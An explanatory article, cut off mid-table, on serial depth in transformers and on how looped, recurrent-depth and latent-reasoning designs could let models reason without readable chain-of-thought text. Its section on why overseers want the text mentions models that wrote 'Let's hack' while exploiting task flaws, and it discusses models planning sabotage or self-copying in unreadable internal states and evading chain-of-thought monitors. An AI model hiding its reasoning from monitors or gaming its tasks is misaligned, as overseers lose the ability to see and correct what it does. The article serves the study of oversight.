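# Serial depth in transformers: how deeper, looped and recurrent-depth models reason without visible text

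## Why hard reasoning has had to pass through visible text

Nearly every large language model in use is a transformer, a neural network that processes text through a stack of layers. The model runs through the stack once for each small piece of text it produces, so the number of layers limits how many steps of computation can build on one another before it has to output something. Researchers call the length of the longest such chain of steps serial depth, though they count it in several ways. When a problem needs more steps than the layers allow, a model can still solve it by writing down intermediate results and reading them back as input. This written working, called the chain of thought, is mostly in ordinary language that people can read, and AI developers use it to check what their models are doing. Designs that add serial depth could let models write down less of their working.

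### One token's way through the layers

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Suppose a model receives "The capital of Peru is" and has to predict the next token. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that initially represents little more than the token and its position. At this stage, the vector for the last token, "is", carries no information about Peru.

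The vectors then pass through the layers in order. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the result for each token separately. The attention block computes three vectors for each token, called the query, key and value. It compares the query of "is" with the key of every token up to and including "is", turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. If the query of "is" matches the key of "Peru", much of what earlier layers have computed about "Peru" ends up in the vector for "is". *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design for translation, with stacks of six layers. GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) has 96. Each block adds its output to the vector it received, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage,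 Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the running sum as a channel that carries information between all the layers.

After the top layer, the model converts the final vector for "is" into a score for every token in its vocabulary and picks one, here most likely "Lima". The computation that produces one token is called a forward pass. The model appends "Lima" to the text, and the new token enters at the bottom of the stack for the next forward pass.

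The model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens at every layer in a key-value cache, so it does not have to recompute them each time. Each new token attends to this history at every layer and adds its own keys and values, as *Rethinking KV Cache Eviction for Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) describes. The cache holds internal states from the whole conversation in a form that people cannot read, but the direction in which information can move prevents it from removing the limit on serial depth.

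### Up and to the right

A transformer's computation forms a grid, with tokens running from left to right and layers from bottom to top. The vector of token t after layer l is h(t, l). Attention in layer l works on the output of layer l − 1, and a mask keeps it from using later tokens, so h(t, l) depends only on h(1, l − 1) through h(t, l − 1). Each step goes up one layer and either stays with the same token or moves to a later one. A result that first appears at layer 40 of one token is available through the cache to layer 41 of the next token, but not to layer 5.

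An upper layer can influence lower layers at later positions only through visible tokens, as Korbak (2025) said in the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*. The model picks its next token from the vector at the top layer, then feeds that token in at the bottom layer. One token from a vocabulary of 150,000 can carry only about 17 bits, while the vector it was picked from holds thousands of numbers.

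Attending to a thousand earlier tokens thus gives a layer more material, but it does not put more layers in sequence. In recurrent networks, an older design, the state at one token feeds into the state at the next, so each token adds a serial step and the chain can grow as long as the text. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) draws this contrast and also describes a more drastic case, experimental models that feed the final vector back in as the next input instead of a token. These models can carry a computation from the last layer back to the first without turning it into readable text.

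Vaswani and colleagues dropped recurrence to speed up training, not for safety. Each step in a recurrent network depends on the one before it, which prevents training from running in parallel. Removing that dependence made training faster but also limited the network's serial depth.

### Ten pointers, twelve layers or four

One prompt that illustrates the limit contains ten lines in shuffled order: A = apple, B = A, C = B, and so on up to J = I. The question is what J stands for. Answering takes ten lookups, each of which depends on the result of the one before. The example assumes that one layer can do one lookup.

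In a twelve-layer model, the first layer brings "I" into the last token's vector, the second uses "I" to find "H", and the tenth finds "apple", with two layers left over. The first token the model outputs is the answer, and the nine letters in between exist only as internal states.

With four layers, the first forward pass gets from J to F and runs out of layers, so the model writes "F". That token enters at the first layer, and the second pass gets from F to B. The model writes "B", and the third pass goes through A to "apple", so the visible text is "F, B, apple".

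In general, a model with L layers needs k/L forward passes, rounded up, to follow k pointers. It writes down an intermediate result after every pass except the last, so adding layers reduces how much it writes, but it needs at least k layers to write none. A one-layer model would have to write all nine letters. The four-layer model writes two, which is enough for a reader to see roughly where the chain went but not to check every link.

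One lookup per layer is a common rule of thumb. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a survey, treats each attention layer as one round of communication, so a question with k hops usually needs at least k layers. In principle a transformer can need fewer, because each layer works on all the lines at once. After one round each line can hold the variable two steps up its chain, after two rounds four steps, and after three rounds eight, so ten pointers would take about four rounds. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, proved that for a task of this kind the number of layers needs to grow only with the logarithm of k.

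Without further training, actual models do far worse than either figure. Jin, Deng and Wang (2026), in *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, gave chains like the one above to thirteen pretrained models with between 16 and 64 layers. The models could follow only 1.4 to 3.6 lines with at least 80% accuracy, and two models from one family, with 32 and 64 layers, both reached only about 2.6. The researchers then trained a small add-on at a single layer of Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model, without changing the original weights. With these 65,537 extra parameters, under 0.01% of the model, it followed chains of 50 lines in one forward pass. The original layers could already do this kind of work, but ordinary training had not taught the model to use them for it. So a model that fails a task without written steps may still have enough depth for it, and a small change may be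 enough to make the model use that depth.

Questions about everyday facts have the same chained form. "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" takes two hops, from Tesla to 86 and from 86 to radon. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, reports January 2026 tests of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which has since been superseded. When it had to reply immediately, the model correctly answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions.

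### Why overseers want the text

Developers now train reasoning models to write long chains of thought before they answer or act. This training mostly rewards the final result rather than the text before it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) points out that the text can therefore contain things that training would discourage in an answer, such as an intention to misbehave. Models that exploited flaws in their tasks have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning. A second program can read the reasoning as the model writes it and block a suspicious action or refer it to a person. Researchers also use the text to find out whether a model recognized that it was being tested, or whether it failed an evaluation because of a bug in the surrounding software.

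OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) treats the chain of thought as one more thing to observe about a model, alongside its actions. No one claims that it is a full record of the computation. What matters on this view is monitorability, or how well an overseer can infer from such observations what the model is doing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, judges that methods for reading a model's internal states do not yet give comparable insight. It advises developers to prefer, all else equal, architectures that need the chain of thought for long serial reasoning.

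### Necessity and habit

The paper by Korbak and colleagues, about forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations, gives the best-known argument for expecting dangerous reasoning to show up in the text. It argues that the most severe harms, such as a model sabotaging its developer's work or copying itself out of the developer's systems, will probably take planning, which requires working memory to store intermediate results and build on them. In a transformer, any sufficiently long chain of serial steps must pass through the chain of thought, because text is the only way for results to return to the lower layers. And since models learn from human writing, they tend to use words in the chain of thought much as people do. So for sufficiently difficult tasks, some of the reasoning has to appear in the text, and by default people can understand it.

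The architectural step is the firmest because it follows from the grid. It applies only to reasoning that is "sufficiently long", and how long that is depends on the model's depth. The other steps are empirical. Korbak and colleagues grant that some harmful acts may need little reasoning, and that the visible part of a plan could look innocent while the incriminating part stays in the model's internal states.

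In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested whether readers can use the text that a model needs to solve a problem. The researchers gave models math problems too hard for them, together with a clue to the answer. Some clues were too complex for the models to decipher without writing. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. Since the models had to write to decipher these clues, the useful finding is that readers could follow what they wrote. Deciphering a clue is a mild stand-in for plotting sabotage, however, and these models had little reason to hide anything.

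A model may also reason in writing because training has inclined it to, even when it could answer directly. Korbak and colleagues call this propensity. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026), Dhoot again tested whether models would follow planted hints, this time with eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models often wrote out the decoding of a hint that they could have decoded silently. Models also have trouble suppressing such text on request. According to *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied only 5% of the time with instructions like reasoning about a genetics problem without the word "chromosome".

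Overseers can read a model's reasoning if it writes it out from habit, but further training could remove the habit, and a model that learned to evade monitors might drop it. Necessity is more reliable, because a model can't simply stop writing what it needs to write. Depth affects only this need. Dhoot measured it as the difference between a model's accuracy at decoding a hint with a chain of thought and its accuracy when it had to answer immediately. For multi-digit multiplication, the difference was large in most of the models, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could manage without writing. The same task may therefore require visible reasoning from one model but not from another. A deeper model may keep writing everything down from habit, so its overseers would see no change in the text even though they could no longer rely on it in the same way.

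Developers can add depth by stacking more layers, each with its own weights. They can also build a looped transformer, which applies the same block of layers a fixed number of times within one forward pass, feeding the block's output back in as input without turning it into a token. Ouro-1.4B, which Jin and colleagues tested, runs four loops over 24 layers, for an effective depth of 96. Or developers can train a recurrent-depth model, such as Huginn, whose loop count can change with each use.

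Until recently, looping was used mainly in research models. In September 2026, a press report said that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains this for general readers. Every transformer already does some reasoning that nobody can read. We don't yet know whether depth will grow enough, by any of these routes, for a model to work through something dangerous from beginning to end without having to write it down.

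## How serial depth is defined and counted

Counting layers is good enough for comparing two transformers of the same design, but researchers don't all mean the same thing by a layer. Some count an attention block and a feed-forward block as one layer, others as two. Most designs also rescale each token's vector at several points, and each of these normalization steps could count as its own layer or as part of a neighboring one. An attention block performs several operations in sequence, so it seems odd to count it the same as a single matrix multiplication. New designs may have nothing that clearly corresponds to a layer.

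Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoid the question by breaking the whole computation into very small operations and counting those. Their measure, called circuit depth, comes from computational complexity theory.

### The longest path through a circuit

A circuit in this sense is a diagram of a calculation, in which wires carry numbers between gates and each gate performs one simple operation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues permit two kinds of gate. One combines two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger. The other applies a function to a single number, and the function must be smooth or made of smooth pieces. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. Gates off that path don't add to the depth, because they can work at the same time as the gates on it. If every gate had its own processor, the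 depth would be roughly the time the calculation takes.

Because a gate combines only two numbers, long sums take several steps. To add eight numbers, a circuit adds them in pairs repeatedly, leaving four numbers, then two, then one, which takes three steps. In general, adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up. Adding 1,152 numbers takes 11 steps, and adding a million takes 20. Most of a transformer's depth comes from sums like these.

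Many different circuits can compute the same function, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the depth of a network as the smallest depth that any suitable circuit achieves:

Depth(f) = the minimum, over circuits C that compute f, of the longest path in C

Without a limit on circuit size, this minimum would mean little, because a huge table listing the right output for every possible input can compute any function with low depth. The definition therefore includes only circuits whose size is polynomial in the number of the network's parameters, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of that number. This excludes the table, whose size grows exponentially.

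Unlike depth, opaque serial depth depends on which points in the circuit people can read. These always include the prompt and the final output, and if the model writes a chain of thought, they include every token of it. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between two readable points that doesn't pass through another one. A model can therefore write a hundred thousand tokens of reasoning and still have only the opaque serial depth of one forward pass.

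### From nine steps to eleven thousand

Nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a large network. But the depth of any circuit that computes the same function is an upper bound on the minimum, and the network as written is nearly such a circuit. The algorithm of Brown-Cohen and colleagues starts at each readable point and traces every branch of the computation until it reaches another readable point. At each operation, it adds the operation's depth to that of the deepest branch connected to it. An operation that combines n numbers has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up.

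Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and then replaces a negative result with zero, which takes 2 steps. Each neuron in the second hidden layer multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step, since the multiplications happen at the same time), adds the four products (2 steps), and replaces a negative result with zero (1 step), for a total of 4 steps. The output only multiplies and adds, which takes 3 steps. The depth is therefore 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. With eight neurons in each hidden layer, the depth would rise only to 11.

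The researchers then applied the method to Gemma 3, a family of Google models with publicly available weights. They calculated the depths by hand and also wrote software to count them automatically. Width here is the length of the vector that represents each token, and all depths are for the longest text each model accepts.

| Model | Layers | Width | Depth, by hand | Depth, by software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
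| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 1,152 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 2,560 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 3,840 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 5,376 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

In the smallest model, 22 of the 26 layers attend to only the last 512 tokens and take 169 steps each. The other four attend to the whole text, up to 32,768 tokens, and take 181 steps each. Looking up the input token's vector and turning the final vector into scores add another 48, for a total of 4,490. Doubling the length of the text would add only 8 steps. The largest model is almost five times as wide as the smallest, but depth per layer rises only from about 173 to 188 steps, so the number of layers accounts for most of the difference in depth between the models.

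The software's figures are 27% to 29% higher because it goes through the program operation by operation and misses shortcuts. For instance, it counts adding a constant as a separate step, even though the constant could be included in the preceding sum. But the software takes seconds, while a careful count by hand can take hours.

### Do experts make a model shallower?

The software needs only a model's design, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues could use it on an untrained mixture-of-experts model. In this kind of model, each layer has many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. This one had 64 experts per layer and used 8 for each token, so about 11 billion of its 91 billion parameters were active for each token. It scored 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. They concluded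 that mixture-of-experts models probably have lower depth than dense ones.

But the mixture-of-experts model also had fewer layers than Gemma 3 12B (28 versus 48) and a smaller width (2,048 versus 3,840). Its score is for a text of 512 tokens, while Gemma's is for the maximum of about 128,000. Cutting Gemma to 28 layers would by itself lower its score to about 6,600, closing roughly two-thirds of the gap.

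The formula that Brown-Cohen and colleagues give for a Gemma 3 layer can be used to estimate the effect of the other differences. Suppose a dense model is built like Gemma 3, but has 28 layers, a width of 2,048 and a 512-token text. With feed-forward blocks and attention heads of typical sizes, it would score about 4,700 by hand and therefore about 6,000 on the software. These differences account for nearly three-quarters of the gap without any experts. Much of the remainder may come from normalization. Gemma 3 normalizes before and after each block, and once more inside the attention block, while a plain transformer normalizes only before each block. Without the extra steps, the estimate for the dense model falls to about 4,400, so the experts would account for very little of the gap.

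It is also not obvious why experts would shorten the path, since they run in parallel and choosing among them adds steps. A developer who puts parameters into experts may choose to build fewer layers, which would make the model shallower. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, used the same software on the newer Gemma 4 family and got the opposite result. The mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion parameters scored 21,235, and the dense model with 31 billion scored 13,750.

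### How depth grows with the text

The exact scores matter less than how they change as a model produces more text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give bounds for several designs in terms of the number of layers (L), the width (D) and the number of tokens (T). L counts attention and feed-forward blocks separately, and O(...) means "at most proportional to".

For an ordinary transformer, the bound is O(L(log T + log D)). Each doubling of the text's length adds only a few steps to every layer that attends to all of it, and making a text a thousand times longer takes about ten doublings.

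For a recurrent network, the bound is O((L + T) log D). The network's longest path passes through the layers and along the text, so the depth grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens.

In continuous latent reasoning, the model uses its final vector, instead of a token, as the next input. If people can't read those vectors, the bound is O(L × T_cot × (log T + log D)), where T_cot is the number of such steps. Each step adds the depth of a full forward pass.

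Ignoring logarithms, with 100 layers and 10,000 steps of reasoning, the longest path is about 100 layers in the ordinary transformer, 10,100 in the recurrent network and a million with latent reasoning. Models with a lasting memory that people can't read have no such bound, because they can indefinitely repeat the cycle of retrieving a stored result, building on it and storing the new result.

### NLS depth and its rules for readable text

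Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the user decide which points are readable. They suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the information at a given point, or looking at what training rewarded there, such as imitating human writing.

Redwood Research turned the second idea into a set of fixed rules in September 2026 and called the result NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. (It has also proposed opaque serial depth as a baseline for what AI companies disclose about their designs.) Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, set out three conditions that a model's outputs must meet to count as readable:

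- The model first learned to produce material that people understand at those outputs. Code, images and audio qualify as well as text, and so does text from another model that meets the rules.
- The outputs come only from the vocabulary that the model learned this way, apart from a few markers with a fixed meaning, such as "end of text". A model that passes on whole vectors, invents new tokens or blends several tokens into one fails this condition.
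- The developer has not turned the tokens into a code for another kind of data. A model trained to pack its internal states into a passage of text and then unpack them would fail.

For the text to count as readable, training must also not send correction signals backward through the tokens, as it does through a model's internal layers. Many tiny corrections could otherwise turn the tokens into a private code. Ordinary later training, such as rewarding correct answers, doesn't affect whether the text counts as readable. Developers can therefore determine a model's NLS depth before training it, from its design and how they plan to train and use it.

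The count covers the whole system. If a model writes plain-text notes to itself, or agents send each other plain-text messages, each token ends the path. If they store or exchange vectors, the path continues from one forward pass to the next. A looped transformer multiplies the depth of its repeated block by the number of loops. If the loops share a key-value cache, a late loop at one token can feed an early loop at the next, so the depth grows with every token.

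### A hundred layers, run once or twice

For a standard transformer in which every layer attends to the whole text, Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula:

NLS depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ context⌉ + 17)

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up, and context is the number of tokens the model can attend to. Each layer has four matrix multiplications in sequence, each of which adds up about as many numbers as the vector has entries, or a few times more. The attention block also adds up contributions from all the tokens in the context. The 17 covers the shorter sum that compares queries with keys, the larger size of the feed-forward block and various single operations.

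Suppose a model has 100 layers, a width of 16,384 and a context of about a million tokens. The width is 2¹⁴, so it adds 4 × 14 = 56 steps per layer. The context is about 2²⁰ tokens, so it adds 20. Each layer therefore takes 56 + 20 + 17 = 93 steps, and the model has an NLS depth of 9,300.

If the model runs through the whole stack twice before it produces a token, the depth doubles to 18,600. Among openly available models with a chain of thought, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000. Reaching 18,600 by widening the vectors would require a width of more than 130 billion. A stack of 50 layers run twice has a depth of 9,300, the same as 100 separate layers, but with half the layer weights.

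In the ten-pointer example, where one layer does one lookup, a single lookup would take 93 of these steps, so none of them is a step of reasoning in the everyday sense.

### Why Gemma 3 1B has two scores

Gemma 3 1B has an NLS depth of 1,954 at its maximum context, less than half the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated by hand for the same context length. A layer that attends to only the last 512 tokens counts as 73 steps instead of 169, and a layer that attends to the whole text counts as 79 instead of 181.

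Part of the difference comes from more powerful gates. Sheffield and colleagues allow a gate to compute any function that takes two 32-bit values and returns one. One gate can then multiply two numbers by their weights, add the products and replace a negative result with zero, which takes three steps under the other rules. Gemma also stores many of its internal numbers in 16 bits, so two fit on each 32-bit wire and the first gate in a sum can handle four numbers at once.

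Normalization matters more, accounting for about four-fifths of the difference per layer. To normalize a vector, the model sums the squares of its entries and then rescales the vector. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count these operations in sequence, for a total of 82 steps per layer. Sheffield and colleagues start the next matrix multiplication on the unscaled vector, compute the scaling factor at the same time and apply it afterward, which adds only a few steps. The gates of Brown-Cohen and colleagues would allow the same trick, so most of the gap between 4,490 and 1,954 comes from how hard each team worked to shorten the path rather than from their definitions.

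Scores from different counts therefore can't be compared directly. By the NLS formula, the imaginary 100-layer model has a depth of 9,300, and Gemma 3 27B, with 62 layers, has a depth of only about 5,300. Gemma's depth by the earlier count is 11,662, and comparing that with 9,300 would wrongly suggest that Gemma is the deeper model.

### Upper bounds and judgment calls

An upper bound shows that a model needs no more than a certain number of steps, but it can't prove that one model is deeper than another, because someone may later find a shallower circuit for either. Sheffield and colleagues recommend stating the depth of a secret design as a multiple of the depth of a public one, using the same rules and the same effort to shorten the path for both. They also replace the polynomial limit on circuit size, which is precise only for a family of growing networks, with a fixed maximum of 10²⁶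 gates.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the definition could also give too low a depth. It takes the minimum over all circuits of acceptable size, and some strange circuit might be shallow without resembling anything the model does. They suggest that for practical decisions, experts could consider only circuits they judge natural.

The choice of what counts as readable can make a much larger difference. DiffusionGemma, a Google model based on the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4, starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Each round passes the current tokens and a vector for each position to the next. Engels and colleagues calculate a depth of 608,016 (28.6 times that of the Gemma model) if the vectors count as unreadable, and 23,571 (1.1 times) if they count as readable. In practice the model usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, which would reduce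 the higher figure by about two-thirds.

Engels and colleagues then tested how much information the vectors contained. They could restrict each vector to tokens with a probability above 3% without hurting the model's performance, and those tokens were mostly guesses at the final text. This supports the lower figure for DiffusionGemma, although they warn that a differently trained model's vectors might be much harder to read. The model still has high depth under Sheffield and colleagues' rules, because blends of tokens go beyond the vocabulary it learned. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, however, would generally count such blends as readable. Fixed rules make the answer predictable, but they don't establish whether people can follow the reasoning.

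Heavy training for correct answers can make a chain of thought hard to understand, but NLS depth also counts every token of garbled text as readable. Sheffield and colleagues chose this deliberately, since nobody can know before training how legible the text will be. They also worry that requiring clean English would tempt developers to train the text to look right, and that it might then no longer reflect the model's reasoning. Two models can therefore have the same NLS depth even if one writes clear explanations and the other writes gibberish, so Sheffield and colleagues recommend measuring monitorability separately.

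### Cheap steps and a borderline case

DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores unusually high for a model with 61 layers. In a normal transformer, each token has one running sum that the blocks add to. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a design with several parallel running sums and a small table that determines how to mix them. Every row and column of the table has to add up to one. The model gets close to this by rescaling the columns, then the rows, and repeating this 20 times.

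Each use of this procedure adds 100 steps to the NLS depth, for a total of 12,200 with two uses per layer. But each use takes in just 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it can't do any planning. Sheffield and colleagues call the high score a flaw in their definition and say that a company could reasonably leave such operations out if it explained why. They also consider larger gates that could do the entire procedure in one step, though other parts of the definition would have to change. The steps may not be necessary, since Yang and Gao (2026), in *mHC-lite*, construct a suitable table without repeated rescaling, by taking a weighted average of tables that only reorder the running sums.

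Leaving out the rescaling procedure, which takes little compute, shortens DeepSeek's longest path by only 25%, to more than 9,000 steps, because other long paths run alongside it. The formula gives under 5,700 steps for a standard 61-layer model with a million-token context, even at a width of 16,384, so the rescaling can't be the whole reason for DeepSeek's high score.

Kimi-K3, another model with a high score, is harder to classify. Many of its layers replace ordinary attention with a state that the model updates at every token, as in a recurrent network. But each update has a simple mathematical form, and two consecutive updates combine into one of the same form. For a million tokens, a circuit can combine the updates in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in about 20 rounds instead of a million updates in a row. Each round takes several steps, so the model is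 deeper than a standard transformer of its size but far shallower than a true recurrent network.

Unlike DeepSeek's rescaling, these updates are part of what the model has learned to do, so there is no clear case for excluding them. Sheffield and colleagues think Kimi-K3's extra depth is somewhat worrying for monitorability, but probably less so than the same depth from additional layers. They suggest that a better measure might weight each path by the amount of computation along it. For now, NLS depth is best at detecting very large changes, such as the thousandfold increase that would come from a thousand steps of latent reasoning. A twofold or threefold difference between unlike designs is much harder to interpret.

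## Which problems extra depth makes solvable

Complexity theorists have long studied which problems shallow circuits can solve and which seem to need deep ones. Researchers have applied these results to transformers by asking how fast the number of layers must grow as the input gets longer. For many problems that seem to require working strictly step by step, the number of layers has to grow very little.

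### Problems sorted by depth

These results use circuits that work on bits, and the number of gates may grow only polynomially with the input length, n. Unlike the two-input gates used for opaque serial depth, gates in most of the classes below can read any number of inputs, so even a long sum can take a fixed number of steps.

| Class | Gates | Depth | A problem in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | NOT, plus AND and OR with any number of inputs | Fixed | Does a text contain the letter q? |
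| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates, which output 1 if more than half their inputs are 1 | Fixed | Did most voters choose yes? |
| NC1 | NOT, plus AND and OR with two inputs | Proportional to log n | Where do five cups end up after n shuffles? |
| TC1 | The same as TC0 | Proportional to log n | Is there a route between two stations on a map of n stations? |

The hierarchy continues with TC2, whose depth grows with (log n)², TC3, whose depth grows with (log n)³, and so on. For an input of a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20 and its square about 400. Together, these classes make up NC, the problems that many processors can solve very quickly in parallel. NC lies inside P, which contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

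Each class in the table contains the one above it. TC0 is provably larger than AC0, because AC0 circuits can't compute whether a long string has an odd number of ones. Most theorists believe that NC1 is larger than TC0 and that P is larger than NC, but neither has been proved.

### Fixed depth, with and without writing

Each transformer layer corresponds to a few rounds of these large gates, so a model with a fixed number of layers is a circuit of fixed depth. The class of problems it can solve depends on how precisely it stores numbers. William Merrill of New York University and Ashish Sabharwal of the Allen Institute for AI showed in 2023 that such a model can solve only TC0 problems if each number has about log n bits. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, found a tighter limit for numbers with a fixed number of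 bits, which real models use. If the model rounds after every addition, it can solve only AC0 problems, so it can't tell whether a long enough string of bits has an odd or even number of 1s. For numbers with about log n bits and the same rounding, they proved the TC0 limit only for fixed-point numbers and left the floating-point case open.

If NC1 is larger than TC0, no transformer of fixed depth can track five cups through arbitrarily many shuffles without writing anything down, but it can with a chain of thought. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer can compute any circuit with T gates, however deep, if it writes a number of steps proportional to T. Each token records the output of one gate, which the model computes by using attention to look up the gate's two inputs and the feed-forward block to apply the gate. Each result goes back in at the bottom layer, so the number of layers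 doesn't limit how long a chain of gates can be. With polynomially many steps, the model can solve every problem in P. However, the construction stores the circuit's wiring in the vectors that mark each token's position, so it may need a different model for each input length.

Short chains of thought add almost nothing in this theory. Suppose a model writes 20 tokens, each "yes" or "no". There are about a million possible chains, and a circuit can use a million copies of itself to check them all at once and keep the one the model would have written. For an input of a million tokens, that is still an acceptable size. A model whose number of written steps grows only with log n therefore stays within the same class. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), by Merrill and Sabharwal, also found that logarithmic chains add little, while chains as long as the input help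 with sequential problems.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to combine a list of shuffles of five objects. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly around 20%, no better than guessing. With a chain of thought, even models with few layers did well. The researchers also trained some models to predict the intermediate results but didn't let them read those results back in. These models still couldn't solve the task, so the benefit came from the extra serial steps rather than the extra information.

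### A thousand pointers in ten rounds

Suppose the pointer example from earlier had 1,024 lines: X1 = apple, X2 = X1, and so on up to X1024 = X1023. Finding the value of X1024 would take 1,024 layers at one lookup per layer. A model with 100 layers would need 11 forward passes and would write down ten intermediate results.

But all the lines can update their pointers at the same time. In each round, every line copies the pointer of the line it points to. X1024 starts out pointing to X1023, which points to X1022, so after the first round X1024 points to X1022. In that same round, X1022's pointer has moved to X1020, so after the second round X1024 points to X1020. The distance each pointer covers doubles every round.

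| Rounds completed | X1024 points to | Lookups covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | X1023 | 1 |
| 1 | X1022 | 2 |
| 2 | X1020 | 4 |
| 3 | X1016 | 8 |
| 9 | X512 | 512 |
| 10 | apple | 1,024 |

After nine rounds, X512 has found "apple", and X1024 copies it in the tenth. A chain twice as long needs one more round, and a chain of a million lines needs 20. The method takes about 10,000 lookups instead of 1,024, but a transformer processes every token at every layer anyway.

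*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proved that transformers can use this kind of doubling for two broad families of problems. The first is regular languages, which cover any yes-or-no question that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can answer in one pass through the text. Tracking the cups qualifies because five cups have only 120 possible orders. Doubling works here because two shuffles in a row can be combined into one, and the model can do this before it knows where the cups started. The updates in Kimi-K3 combine in pairs for the same reason.

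For an input of n tokens, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 ordinary layers are enough. A looped transformer can do it by running a block of eight layers ⌈log₂ n⌉ times and then nine more layers once. By the first formula, 32 layers can handle 64 tokens, 80 layers about 262,000, and 100 layers about 8.4 million. (The paper gives 107 tokens for 32 layers and 440,000 for 80, but those figures ignore the rounding.)

The second family is graph connectivity, the station problem in the table. For every pair of stations, the model records whether a route of at most one step connects them, then at most two, four, eight and so on. A route of up to eight steps exists if some station in between is within four steps of both ends. This takes 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers for n stations, so 32 layers are enough for 128 stations and 80 for about 2.1 billion. But space is a much tighter limit than depth in this construction, because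 the model also needs n³ blank tokens to work in. That is about 2.1 million tokens for 128 stations and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion.

The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. To test this, Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences of shuffles. For the best run at each depth, they recorded the longest sequence the model could follow with at least 95% accuracy. Each doubling of that length took about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in the formula. Making the vectors wider helped much less. In six-layer models, doubling the width added only about seven tokens to that length, although they tried just four widths.

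These models trained only on shuffles. Models can evidently learn the doubling trick, or something close to it, when trained for a specific task, whereas the models that Jin and colleagues tested did not learn it from ordinary pretraining.

### Loops, blank tokens and written steps

The doubling method has a problem with shuffled lists because a token can attend only to earlier tokens, so a line can't attend to one further down. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, solve this by adding blank padding tokens after the input. These tokens form a series of blocks, each as long as the input, and at each layer a new block attends to the entire previous block. With ten layers and 1,024 lines of one token each, this would take about 10,000 blank tokens.

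Padding lets a model do more computation in parallel but adds no depth. With polynomially many blank tokens, transformers of fixed depth can solve exactly the problems in TC0. If the loop count can also grow with (log n)ᵈ, they can solve exactly those in TCᵈ, and raising d lets them solve any problem in NC, all without writing readable text. These proofs assume a simplified form of attention that puts all its weight on the best-matching tokens. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that if numbers have a fixed number of bits, the looped models can solve only problems in ACᵈ, the class with the same depth but no majority gates. A chain of thought can solve problems that this looping can't, assuming that P is larger than NC.

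Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, explain the difference in terms of circuits. A chain of thought computes a circuit one gate at a time, so the number of written steps depends on the circuit's size. A looped transformer can compute all the gates at the same level together, so the number of loops depends on the circuit's depth. They prove that (log n)ᵏ loops can solve every problem in TCᵏ, while the same number of written steps can only solve problems in the next class down, TCᵏ⁻¹. They also trained models on four tasks with shallow circuits. The table shows their accuracy in percent.

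| Task | 8 loops | 8 written steps | 64 written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining 64 shuffles | 100.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Finding whether a route exists | 99.0 | 81.0 | 100.0 |
| Evaluating an arithmetic expression | 99.7 | 47.3 | 82.5 |
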